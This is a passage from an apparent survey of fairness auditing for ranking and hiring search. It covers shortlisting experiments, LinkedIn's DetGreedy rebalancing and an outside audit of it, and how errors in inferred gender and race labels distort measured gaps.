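All these metrics assume that attention turns into opportunity at the same rate for every group. Fabris and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 with online participants who shortlisted fictional candidates for ten jobs in Western Europe. The researchers gave half the candidates European names and half non-European names, and designed both groups to be equally qualified.

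Ranking candidates by fitness gave the two groups nearly equal exposure, but non-Europeans were still 12% less likely to be shortlisted. The gap was 19% in the settings where participants relied most on rank. An exposure metric would have passed these lists. Where participants relied less on rank, even lists that strongly favoured one group led to nearly equal shortlisting, so an exposure metric would have flagged lists that did little harm.

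The disadvantage was concentrated among candidates presented as recent migrants, whose profiles listed foreign employers and universities. They had a 12% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 17% for Europeans and 18% for non-Europeans who differed from Europeans only in name. The gap could reflect prejudice against foreign institutions, or it could reflect wording, because the researchers used less common terms for the same experience in the recent migrants' profiles. Separate raters who couldn't see names, employers or universities also scored these profiles lower, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 3.28 for the other non-Europeans. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

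Page design changed how much rank mattered. Participants made 27% of their picks from the bottom half of the list when full profiles were visible and 22% when they had to click for details. An attention curve measured on one version of a site may therefore be wrong after a redesign. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 people with recruiting experience do a shorter version of the task. Most read from the top down, and some compared later candidates with a strong one they had seen early. But two moved both down and up the list, which none of the attention models above allows for. Several treated local experience as a sign that someone would fit in, a preference that would persist even if the engine gave every group equal exposure.

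The main experiment used paid online participants with nothing at stake in the hire, and its biased lists were more extreme than most real ones, so the gaps may be a different size among real recruiters. Fabris and colleagues do not conclude that fair ranking is useless, since the lists that put non-Europeans first reduced the overall shortlisting gap to 1%. They recommend monitoring who gets shortlisted as closely as who gets ranked. That requires records held by the employer or the site, which an outside auditor usually can't see.

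## LinkedIn Talent Search: the company's metrics and an outside audit

LinkedIn has published some findings from its own records. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, by the LinkedIn researchers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, explains how the company measured the gender balance of its recruiter search, changed the ranking and tested the change on real recruiters. Six years later, Behzad and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent study of the same tool.

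### Why LinkedIn changed its ranking

LinkedIn Talent Search is the search tool inside LinkedIn Recruiter. The company says 5.7 million people at 1.1 million companies use Recruiter. A recruiter enters job titles, skills and other criteria, and gets a ranked list of candidates, 25 per page. The ranking score combines estimates of how qualified a candidate is and how likely they are to respond.

The second estimate can put women at a disadvantage even if the engine has no data on gender. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?*, LinkedIn's algorithms did not use names, ages, genders or races but still detected differences in behaviour. Men often approached recruiters more aggressively and listed more skills in which they were less proficient. In 2018 LinkedIn added a separate step that rebalances the list after the engine has scored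 everyone.

### Skew, MinSkew and NDKL

Geyik and colleagues measure balance with skew, the logarithm of a group's share of the top-k divided by its baseline share:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{s_{g,k}}{b_g}$$

Here $s_{g,k}$ is group $g$'s share of the top-k and $b_g$ is its baseline. A group at its baseline scores 0, a group with half its baseline share scores −0.69, and a group with twice its baseline share scores +0.69. (The paper's own example gives −0.3 for a group at half its baseline, which is the base-10 logarithm, although its formula uses the natural one.)

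In the list M M F M M F M F F F, with a baseline of one half, women's skew is ln(0.33/0.5) = −0.41 at rank 3 and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 at rank 5. At rank 2 it is undefined, because the first two people are men and zero has no logarithm. An auditor who studies the first few ranks therefore has to drop such lists or adjust the formula, and dropping them would remove the worst cases.

MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group. In the example, it is the women's skew, −0.92 at rank 5. In the mirror-image list, it is also −0.92, but this is the men's skew.

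MinSkew is never above zero, because one group can gain share only if another loses it. Averaging MinSkew across searches therefore doesn't cancel out opposite errors. An engine that favoured men in half of its searches and women in the other half would have a clearly negative average MinSkew, and so would one that ordered people at random.

Skew also changes more for a small group than for a large one when the same number of people are misplaced. Suppose women are 20% of the candidates, so that a balanced first page has five of them. With three women on the page, women's skew is −0.51 and men's is +0.10. With seven, women's skew is +0.34 and men's is −0.11. Both pages are two women away from balance, but MinSkew is −0.51 for the first and −0.11 for the second.

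Skew needs a cut-off, so Geyik and colleagues add a measure that covers the whole list. NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence) adapts Yang and Stoyanovich's rKL by comparing the top of the list with the baseline at every rank:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g s_{g,i}\ln\frac{s_{g,i}}{b_g}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDKL sets Z to the sum of the weights, whereas rKL sets it to the total for the worst possible order. NDKL is therefore a weighted average of the divergences, and its maximum is not fixed at 1. The ten-result list scores 0.30. It would score 0.48 with all five men first and 0.16 with men and women strictly alternating. As with rND, no order of these ten people can score zero.

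### How DetGreedy works

LinkedIn's rebalancing step is an algorithm called DetGreedy (short for "deterministic greedy"). It takes the scored candidates and a target share for each group, and fills the list from the top. At each rank k:

1. Multiply each group's target share by k. Rounding down gives the group's minimum number of places so far, and rounding up gives its maximum.
2. If any group is below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are.
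3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

Suppose the ten-result list is sorted by score and the target is one half. At rank 1 both groups have a minimum of zero places and a maximum of one, so the top scorer, a man, goes first. At rank 2 each group must have one place, so the highest-scoring woman moves up from rank 3. At rank 3 either group is allowed, and the next man takes the place because he has the higher score. The pattern repeats down the list, giving M F M F M F M F M F.

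| k | Women's skew, original list | Women's skew after DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | undefined | 0 |
| 3 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 5 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| 8 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Women are never more than one place short, but men get every place that rounding leaves open. The published version of the algorithm compares candidates from different groups in steps 2 and 3, although Behzad and colleagues say it never does. These comparisons are why the higher-scoring group comes out slightly ahead at the very top.

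Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the minimums with two or three groups, provided each group has enough candidates. With four or more groups it can fail, because two groups can both need the same place in the ranking to meet their minimums. They also designed three other algorithms that are more cautious, and compared all four on a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. Of the four, DetGreedy kept the most high-scoring candidates near the top. LinkedIn chose it partly for that reason and partly because it was simple to build.

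LinkedIn sets the target by counting the inferred genders of everyone who matches the recruiter's search. Geyik and colleagues argue that this gives qualified people an equal chance whatever their gender, if "qualified" means matching the search. That definition is generous, since a search for "Python" also matches people who barely know it. Like any re-ranking, DetGreedy also can't help a woman the engine failed to retrieve.

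### LinkedIn's own test

In 2018 LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw rebalanced lists, and the other half saw lists ordered by score.

| Measure | Order of score | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A search counted as representative if both genders had at least their minimum number of places at every rank. The MinSkew figures mean that the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share of the top 100 before the change and about 99% after it. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, which was well within chance. LinkedIn then switched on the rebalancing for all Recruiter users.

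The new figure is as good as it could be. If a gender's fair share of the top 100 is 42.6 places, the closest the engine can get is 42 or 43. When the groups are similar in size, this rounding alone gives an average MinSkew@100 of about −0.01.

The experiment shows that DetGreedy worked as LinkedIn intended, with no measurable harm to recruiters. It is much weaker evidence that women benefited. The paper reports the total number of messages but not how many went to women, although LinkedIn had the data to check. Recruiters may have contacted the same people as before and scrolled past the others. Fabris and colleagues' shortlisting experiment found that equal exposure can still lead to unequal selection.

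### Looking in from outside

Behzad and colleagues worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. A full Recruiter account requires a well-established company, a meeting with a LinkedIn representative and many thousands of dollars a year per recruiter. They used Recruiter Lite instead, which costs $170 a month after a free trial and has tighter limits:

- It shows the names only of people within three steps of the account holder in LinkedIn's network of connections. Behzad and colleagues estimate that this covers about 4.5 million people. LinkedIn had more than 630 million members in 2019.
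- Everyone else appears as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member", whom an auditor can't label.
- A search shows at most 1,000 results, and the account can view at most 2,000 different candidates a day.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the outside auditors collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They ran all the searches from New York and repeated many of them over five days. Their software never clicked on a profile, because LinkedIn uses those clicks to adjust later rankings.

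The researchers inferred gender from first names, mostly using US government records of baby names. In a check of 5,700 profiles, these labels matched the researchers' judgement 95% of the time. Their race labels were much less reliable. For race, they compared only non-Hispanic white candidates with everyone else and found no consistent pattern.

Forty of the searches were plain job titles, such as "civil engineer", for which the auditors collected the top 200 candidates in the New York area. These lists have no good baseline. DetGreedy aims for the gender mix of everyone who matches the search, which can't be determined from the top 200 of a much longer list, and national workforce figures may not fit New York. Compared with either the gender mix of the top 200 or the national figures, women were underrepresented near the top for software developers and construction managers, while men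 were underrepresented for human resources managers and interior designers. The engine may therefore have favoured whichever gender already dominates the job.

To get a proper baseline, the researchers needed lists they could read to the end. They had an OpenAI model turn real LinkedIn job advertisements into detailed searches, then narrowed each search by hand until it returned no more than about 1,000 people. This produced 38 searches, many of which still returned large numbers of anonymous members. For example, 541 of the 993 people returned in a search for health insurance eligibility specialists were anonymous. Only 12 searches met the researchers' limit of about 1% anonymous members, and the researchers found eight of those by looking specifically for searches that would meet it. Nearly all 12 were for technology jobs such as software engineer or AI researcher, so the audit's most complete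 data covers a narrow part of the labour market.

### What the audit found

Behzad and colleagues report that women were under-represented in the first 25 ranks of nearly every position-specific search, and that the gap had mostly disappeared by rank 75 to 100. In the 12 cleanest searches, women's skew ranged from about −1.5 to +1.5, while men's mostly stayed between −0.4 and +0.4.

They then compared average MinSkew at the end of each of the first four pages with LinkedIn's figure of −0.011. The average was lower at all four points (p < 0.001).

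| Rank | Average MinSkew | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 |

At rank 25, the worse-off gender typically had about 70% of its baseline share. A working DetGreedy would leave it less than one place short of its full baseline share. If women were 30% of the candidates, that share would be seven or eight places on the first page, and a skew of −0.36 would give them about five. Wrong gender labels could shift the count by about one person per page, which is too little to explain the whole difference.

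The figure for rank 100 is also statistically compatible with the −0.259 that LinkedIn measured without rebalancing. The lists the auditors saw were therefore clearly less balanced than those in LinkedIn's 2018 test, but it is harder to tell whether they were biased against women.

### How much of the gap is chance?

A p-value below 0.001 sounds conclusive, but it only rules out an average of −0.011, and a fair engine that ignored gender would fail the same test. With 30% women on a long list, a random order has an average MinSkew of about −0.2 at rank 25 and −0.1 at rank 100. The observed values are roughly twice as far from zero, and that comparison is more informative than the one with LinkedIn's figure. (The paper's printed test statistics match a comparison with zero, which MinSkew can't exceed. The confidence intervals exclude −0.011 anyway, so the conclusion stands.)

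The test also pools 72 searches with up to 15% of candidates hidden, instead of using the 12 clean ones. At least 34 of those 72 searches must be the plain job titles that lack a reliable baseline. Hidden candidates take up places in the ranking without counting as women or men, which can make both groups look underrepresented.

The audit's own random baseline shows this effect. Behzad and colleagues shuffled the candidates in each search and measured how far each gender's share of the top-k fell below its overall share. Even in the shuffled lists, both genders' shares fell about three percentage points, which would be impossible if every candidate had a gender label.

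| Average shortfall, in percentage points | Rank 25 | Rank 50 | Rank 75 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, plain job titles | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Women, position-specific searches | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Women, shuffled lists | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Men, plain job titles | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Men, position-specific searches | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Men, shuffled lists | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

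The useful comparison is between the real lists and the shuffled ones. At rank 25, women were a little under two percentage points worse off in the real lists, and men were about two points better off. Two points is half a person on a 25-person page. The shortfall varied by about nine points from search to search, so with roughly 30 searches of each kind, an average difference of two points could be due to chance. But the difference is in the same direction for both kinds of search, so a small real gap is more likely than not.

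These averages don't support the claim that the gap fades, at least for the position-specific searches, where women's shortfall was slightly larger at rank 100 than at rank 25. The gap fades in the paper's charts partly because, when the baseline is the share of women in the full list, any ranking must match it by the last rank. Six of the eight specially selected searches returned between 111 and 166 people, so the top 100 was most of the list. If 30 of 111 candidates were women and the engine ranked them all last, women's share of the top 100 would still be only eight percentage points below their share of the full list.

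Fading is also poor evidence for the audit's conclusion that LinkedIn probably still rebalances its lists by gender, because shuffled lists get closer to the baseline further down too.

Women's skew varies widely for a similar reason. Women are usually the smaller group in technology searches, and skew exaggerates gaps for smaller groups. The audit found no correlation between skew and group size, but correlation measures whether skew tends to rise or fall with size, and size mainly affects how widely the values spread.

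### Correcting for whole people

A top three can't be exactly half women. Behzad and colleagues correct for such limits by calculating the smallest skew possible at each rank with whole numbers of people and subtracting it from the size of the observed skew. Women's skew in the 12 clean searches remained well below −0.011 at the top.

The correction is incomplete. With a target of one half, a top three can come closest with either one woman or two. Two women give a skew of +0.29 and one gives −0.41, so the formula uses two women as the closest achievable result and subtracts 0.29 from the size of the measured skew. The order M F M, which DetGreedy would produce, therefore still has a corrected skew of −0.12. This bias shrinks quickly with depth and is far too small to explain a value of −0.36 at rank 25, but it matters in the first few ranks.

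### Has LinkedIn changed its aim?

The comparison figure comes from a 2019 paper about a 2018 experiment, and LinkedIn has since described its approach differently. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into "equal AI treatment", which every model should meet by default, and "product equity", which covers additional steps to improve outcomes for particular groups.

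For recruiter search, equal treatment means predictive parity. Among people with the same score, the outcome the model predicts should be equally common in every group. If the model predicts replies to recruiters, for instance, women with a score of 0.3 should reply as often as men with the same score. An engine can meet this standard and still rank women lower if women with the same skills reply less often. A similar problem led LinkedIn to rebalance its lists. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that the standard may only preserve the status quo. They defend it as a way to keep the model from adding to existing bias, while other parts of the product address the bias itself.

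They classify DetGreedy-style rebalancing as product equity and describe a version that matches each page of results to the mix of qualified candidates. They don't say whether LinkedIn still uses it. Behzad and colleagues saw dips and peaks in skew near ranks 25, 50 and 75, where pages end, and suggest that some page-level adjustment could be the cause. But a page-by-page system should be most balanced at those ranks, and the average MinSkew there was far from zero.

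LinkedIn may have dropped or weakened the rebalancing, it may apply it differently in Recruiter Lite, or it may balance the list against a pool that includes people the account can't see, although that last explanation is less plausible for the 12 clean searches. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, and it includes no reply from LinkedIn. An outsider also can't test predictive parity, which requires the scores and the outcomes. The audit is therefore good evidence that LinkedIn's 2018 result no longer describes what at least some recruiters see, but it doesn't show that LinkedIn fails the standard it adopted in 2023.

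### Who stays on the list from day to day?

A recruiter who repeats a search wants new faces, while a candidate wants to stay visible. Behzad and colleagues measured how long women and men kept their places with a churn rate, the share of a group's members in the top-k on one day who have left it by a later day:

$$\text{Churn}_g(k) = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ in the top-}k \text{ on the first day only}}{\text{members of } g \text{ in the top-}k \text{ on the first day}}$$

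If ten women are in the top 25 on Monday and six of them are still there on Tuesday, women's churn is 0.4. In the position-specific searches, 45% of the women and 38% of the men in the top 25 had left by the next day, and about 70% of each group had left after four days. Shuffling the list every day would replace nearly 90% of the top 25.

According to the paper's text, women left the top 25 and the top 50 more often than men, by about 0.07. The paper's regression, which covers 48 searches and controls for the number of days between lists, gives a gap of 0.071 for the top 25 but 0.037 for the top 50. Both are statistically significant, and there is no gap at ranks 75 and 100. Each extra day between lists added 0.14 to churn in the top 25, so the gender gap there equals about half a day of ordinary turnover.

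The result for the top 25 is fairly solid, because it appears in both kinds of search. The result for the top 50 comes almost entirely from the searches for plain job titles. In the position-specific searches, women and men left the top 50 at about the same rate the next day (0.262 and 0.263), and after four days men had left slightly more often.

An engine could produce this gap even if it reshuffled women's and men's profiles in the same way. Someone at rank 24 leaves the top 25 by dropping two places, while someone at rank 3 has to drop 23. If women rank lower within the first page, more of them will fall off it through ordinary reshuffling. The regression doesn't include starting rank, so it can't separate this effect from a separate disadvantage. People may also leave the top 25 because they found a job, and Recruiter Lite doesn't show who is looking for one.

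### What the auditors want from LinkedIn

Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for four kinds of access, and each would remove a specific weakness in their audit:

- Direct access to Talent Search for researchers, without the limits of a personal account. This would reveal the hidden candidates and give every search a proper baseline.
- Documentation of the current ranking and rebalancing methods, so that auditors can test what LinkedIn does now instead of what it did in 2018.
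- Privacy-protected access to members' demographic data, or at least group totals by state or city, to replace guessed labels and national workforce figures.
- Artificial profiles that real recruiters can't see. Behzad and colleagues tried to create matched profiles themselves, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks got in the way, and the attempt raised ethical concerns.

Documentation would probably be the easiest of these to provide, and recruiters could use it too. NYU Tandon's *LinkedIn Recruiter needs a 'nutrition label,' researchers say* describes a proposal by Mona Sloane, Julia Stoyanovich and others for LinkedIn to show recruiters the criteria behind their search results. The artificial profiles would help most in explaining a gap, because they would allow controlled experiments.

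In 2023 Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues wrote that LinkedIn would explore audits by "vetted external expert groups". That would give auditors better data, but LinkedIn would choose the auditors. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also described "diversity nudges", which tell recruiters when one gender is under-represented in their results. Behzad and colleagues saw no nudges in their searches.

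## Measuring fairness when group membership is guessed

Like most outside auditors, Behzad and colleagues had to guess each candidate's gender and race, so demographic data was among the things they wanted from LinkedIn. Companies often lack this data too. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. How much wrong guesses distort an audit depends on which candidates are mislabeled and where they rank.

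### How auditors guess

Auditors usually guess gender by looking up first names in a table, such as US baby-name records, and picking the gender more common for each name. This works for names that belong almost entirely to one gender. It is unreliable for names that women and men share, and it labels every non-binary person as a woman or a man. Some auditors keep the probability of each gender instead of picking a label, as in the resume audit's regressions and the Viable-Λ test.

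For race in the US, the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the probability that someone belongs to group $r$, based on their surname and area:

$$\text{probability of group } r = \frac{u_r v_r}{\sum_k u_k v_k}$$

Here $u_r$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, $v_r$ is the share of the whole group that lives in that area, and the sum covers every group. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 4,000 of its white residents live in the area, the formula gives an 80% chance that someone there with that surname is Black.

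BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The method also assumes that a surname reflects its owner's race, which may be false for a woman who took her husband's name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compares the results of a version of BISG that adds first names with the self-reported race of voters in six southern states.

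| Self-reported race | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Marriage explains much of the difference for Asian and Hispanic women. Dasanaike looked at Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same new surname. The method labelled 10.9% of them correctly from their current surname and 50.6% from their earlier one.

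BISG also needs an address, which search results rarely show. Behzad and colleagues had only names, and the race labels their software assigned matched human annotators' labels 65.5% of the time.

Other software guesses group membership from photographs. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested one such program, DeepFace, and found that it tended to label women as men and members of racial minorities as white. Audits that rely on this method also exclude anyone without a photograph.

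Auditors can also pay people to label the photographs. Ghosh and colleagues had three online workers label each face and kept the majority answer, which left 2% to 6% of people without a label. They called the result "perceived" race because nobody can determine a person's race from a face. Perceived race is sometimes the right thing to measure. Airbnb uses it to study discrimination by hosts, who react to what they see. It also suits a study of how recruiters respond to photographs better than a study of a search engine that never processes them.

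### How accurate is accurate enough?

The best way to check guessed group membership is to compare it with what people report about themselves. Voter files make this possible for race in a few US states, but voters may differ from the people on a hiring site. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, advise auditors to measure error rates on the population they audit.

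Comparing software's guesses with those of human annotators is a weaker check. If both guesses are based only on a name that women and men share, they can agree and still be wrong.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose a method is right nine times in ten for everyone, and 100 people on a list of 1,000 are Black. It correctly labels 90 of them as Black, but it also labels 90 of the other 900 as Black, so half of its "Black" labels are wrong. The result was similar when Imana and colleagues applied BISG to a sample of North Carolina voters, labelling people whenever the probability passed 50%. About 47% of the people it labelled Black were white. Auditors should therefore report the error rate for each group.

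### What wrong labels do to a gap

Let $s$ be the true share of women in some part of a list, $p$ the fraction of men whom the auditor labels as women, and $q$ the fraction of women whom the auditor labels as men. The share of women that the auditor sees is

$$\hat{s} = (1-q)\,s + p\,(1-s)$$

Suppose women are 40% of the pool but 20% of the top ranks, and the guessed labels are wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men. The auditor would then count 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42% women in the pool and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26% in the top ranks, and would measure a gap of 16 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

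If the error rates are the same at every rank, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $1 - p - q$, which is 0.8 here. Skew shrinks too, from −0.69 to −0.48. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, similarly prove that labelling everyone by their most likely group shrinks the difference in outcomes between two groups, even when the underlying probabilities are exactly right, provided names have no separate link to the outcome.

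In a short list, the bigger problem is random noise. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in the top five is 41%. The list M M F M M F M F F F has one woman in its top five. Mislabeling her changes the count to zero, and mislabeling the man at rank 1 changes it to two. Averaging over many lists reduces this noise but not the shrinkage.

If the auditor mislabels one group more often than another, comparing the list with a baseline from outside the list can show a false gap. Suppose women are 40% of the list at every depth, and the auditor labels 30% of women as men and 5% of men as women. The list then appears to be 31% women at every depth. It correctly looks fair when compared with its own overall mix, but appears to fall nine percentage points short when compared with workforce statistics that put women at 40%.

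Labeling errors that differ by rank can mislead the auditor, whichever baseline the auditor uses. If women are 40% of the list at every rank, but the auditor mislabels 30% of the women near the top as men and makes no other errors, the top ranks appear to have only 28% women. Errors can also hide a real gap of 20 points. If women are 40% of the list but 20% of the top ranks, and the auditor labels a quarter of the men there as women, the top ranks appear to have 40% women.

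BISG could easily make errors of this kind. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) cites a finding by Argyle and Barber that the method disproportionately classifies minorities in wealthier and more educated areas as white. If an engine ranks people with degrees and senior jobs higher, many of those misclassified people will be near the top of its lists. An auditor would then undercount minorities there, where the count matters most, and exaggerate any gap.

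Studies outside search have found that guessing group membership can make gaps look too large or too small. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. Imana and colleagues cite work by Rieke and others on Uber users, in which guessed race misstated the size of a gap but was still useful for detecting its direction. If errors in the guessed labels don't depend on rank, finding a clear gap is fairly strong evidence that a gap exists, but finding no gap is weak evidence that there is none.

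### Why an audit needs an assumption about its errors

An auditor can't find out from the labels alone whether errors depend on rank. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, prove that this makes an assessment impossible without further assumptions. Their proof describes two situations that look identical from outside. Applied to gender, with equal numbers of women and men, it goes like this:

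- The engine ranks every man above every woman, and all the labels are right.
- The engine ignores gender, but the auditor labels everyone in the top half as a man and everyone in the bottom half as a woman.

In both cases the auditor sees a list with men on top and women below, even though one engine is as unfair as possible and the other is perfectly fair. Collecting more lists would not help the auditor tell them apart.

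Real labelling methods are rarely that bad, so an auditor needs to know what is safe to assume about them. Ghazimatin and colleagues find two assumptions that let an auditor recover the true value.

Assumption I is that, among people of the same true gender, the label has no connection with rank. This is plausible when the auditor guesses gender from first names and the engine ranks people on something unrelated to names. The correction reverses the shrinkage:

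$$\text{true gap} = \frac{\text{observed gap}}{1-p-q}$$

Assumption II is that, among people with the same label, true gender has no connection with rank. This could happen if the engine itself relied on the guessed label. The correction is then

$$\text{true gap} = \text{observed gap} \times (a - b)$$

where $a$ is the share of women among everyone in the pool labelled as a woman, and $b$ is the share of women among everyone labelled as a man.

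In the example with one wrong label in ten, the observed gap was 16 points. Under Assumption I, the corrected gap is 16 / 0.8 = 20 points. Under Assumption II, 36 of every 42 people labelled as women are women, and so are 4 of every 58 people labelled as men. So $a - b$ is about 0.79, and the corrected gap is 16 × 0.79, or about 12.6 points. The two corrections move the figure in opposite directions, so an auditor who picks the wrong assumption gets further from the true gap than one who makes no correction.

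The same two factors apply to rND, which is built from such gaps. Ghazimatin and colleagues also derive corrections for a comparison of exposure and for a pairwise measure that, like the Mann-Whitney U test, counts how often members of one group rank above members of the other.

They tested the corrections on four datasets with known groups:

| People ranked | Ranked by | Group guessed | Assumption | Accuracy of labels | Mislabelled in each group |
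|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 209,000 authors | Number of fans | Gender | I | 90% | 9% and 12% |
| 2,900 footballers | Market value | English or German | I | 77% | 16% and 33% |
| 61,000 defendants | Predicted reoffending | African-American or not | II | 62–63% | 29–35% and 39–50% |
| 2,000 fictional employees | Predicted years in role | Single or not | II | 60–70% | 5–26% and 68–87% |

For the authors and footballers, the corrected values were much closer to the truth on all three metrics. For the defendants and employees, the corrections reduced the average error in exposure and in the pairwise measure. The corrections worked poorly on rND for the employees, probably because the dataset was small. They also worked poorly for the defendants with one of the four labelling models, which may have violated the assumption.

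The tests of Assumption II are less informative about real search engines because the researchers made the assumption true by feeding the guessed labels into the ranking model. The tests show that the formula works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds. Checking the assumption on a real site would require a set of people whose true groups are known, which the auditor lacks.

In simulations, the corrected values varied widely for small datasets and approached the true values as the number of people grew from 100 to 100,000. Most audited lists are at the small end of that range. The correction for Assumption I also becomes unstable when $p + q$ is close to 1, because the labels then contain almost no information about gender and the correction divides by almost zero.

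### When the engine guesses too

LinkedIn's rebalancing step uses inferred gender, so wrong labels can affect the ranking itself as well as the audit. Ghosh and colleagues tested how inferred labels affect re-ranking. They used one of LinkedIn's alternatives to DetGreedy to re-rank lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 show-jumping riders, first with the best available labels (self-identified gender and perceived race) and then with labels that contained the mistakes of real inference software.

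For the chess players, re-ranking with guessed labels produced much less fair lists than re-ranking with the best labels. With one name classifier, the result was less fair than the original list. The classifier had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, so places meant for Hispanic men went to other people, and it had labelled three Hispanic men as white. Hispanic men ended up with less representation than in the original list. The riders' lists came out closer to the ideal on average, although some groups still ended up worse off.

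Ghosh and colleagues conclude that companies should not re-rank with inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate. That may be too strict for gender in countries where most first names indicate gender, but race labels inferred from names alone are far less accurate than that.

Auditors can also be misled when they make the same labelling mistakes as the search engine. In the earlier pool, 40% of people are women but 42% are labelled as women. If an engine rebalances the top ranks until 42% of the people there are labelled as women, an auditor who uses the same name table sees a perfect match. But many of the high-scoring people labelled as women are men. In the original top ranks, only 18 of every 26 people with that label were women. If that mix persists, women make up about 31% of the rebalanced top ranks, and the auditor misses a nine-point gap. Neither of the two assumptions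 holds here, because rank depends on both the label and the true gender. An auditor of an engine that rebalances should therefore get labels from a different source.

### Estimating shares without labelling individuals

Metrics such as rND and skew depend only on each group's share of the top-k, so the auditor doesn't have to know who belongs to which group. Adding up each person's group probabilities seems an obvious way to estimate those shares without assigning anyone to a group. In the Florida voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each voter their most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the BISG probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

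Averaging works less well for gaps, because the probabilities describe the pool as a whole. In the running calculation, someone labelled as a woman has an 86% chance of being one and someone labelled as a man has a 7% chance. Averaging these gives 40% women for the pool, which is correct, but 27.4% for the top ranks, where the true figure is 20%. The estimated gap is therefore 12.6 points, even smaller than with plain labels. Averaging gives the same answer as Assumption II because it implicitly makes that assumption.

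Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, use a better approach called quantification, which estimates group shares directly and corrects for the classifier's known mistakes. The difficulty is that mistakes vary by query. A classifier that reads most first names well might do badly on a search for Mandarin translators, because many Chinese names don't indicate gender once they are written in the Latin alphabet. The method therefore measures the errors afresh for each query:

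1. Gather items whose groups are known, and split them into two sets.
2. Train a classifier on one set to guess an item's group.
3. Run the query on the other set, using the same search engine as in the audit. This returns results that resemble the audited ones but have known groups.
4. Compare the classifier's guesses with the true groups in those results to get the error rates for this query.
5. Apply the classifier to the audited results, and use the error rates to work back to the true share of each group in each top-k.
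6. Put the estimated shares into a metric such as rKL.

In its simplest form, step 5 solves the earlier equation for the true share:

$$s = \frac{\hat{s} - p}{1 - p - q}$$

If 26% of the top ranks are labelled as women and one label in ten is wrong, the corrected share of women is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20, which matches the true share. The most accurate version, KDEy, takes the full distribution of the classifier's probabilities and finds the mix of groups that would best reproduce it.

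Jaenich and colleagues tested the method on 97 queries over Wikipedia articles from the TREC fair ranking competition, and used 10,000 labelled articles for the corrections. The table shows the average error in rKL when each characteristic had several groups.

| Characteristic | Counting labels | KDEy | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.212 | 0.132 | 38% |
| Gender | 0.068 | 0.037 | 46% |
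| Age of topic | 0.173 | 0.129 | 25% |

With only two groups, the gains were small. The error in rND for gender fell from 0.014 to 0.011, and the difference from plain counting was not statistically significant for any of the three characteristics. The corrections from Ghazimatin and colleagues did no better than plain counting and did worse on geography (0.020 compared with 0.013). A simpler quantification method also did worse than counting in some tests, so the advantage comes from KDEy more than from quantification in general.

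These results may not carry over to hiring sites. The classifier used the text of an encyclopedia article, which reveals much more than a name does. The method corrects for differences between queries but applies the same error rates at every depth of a list, so it would not account for a classifier that makes more mistakes near the top.

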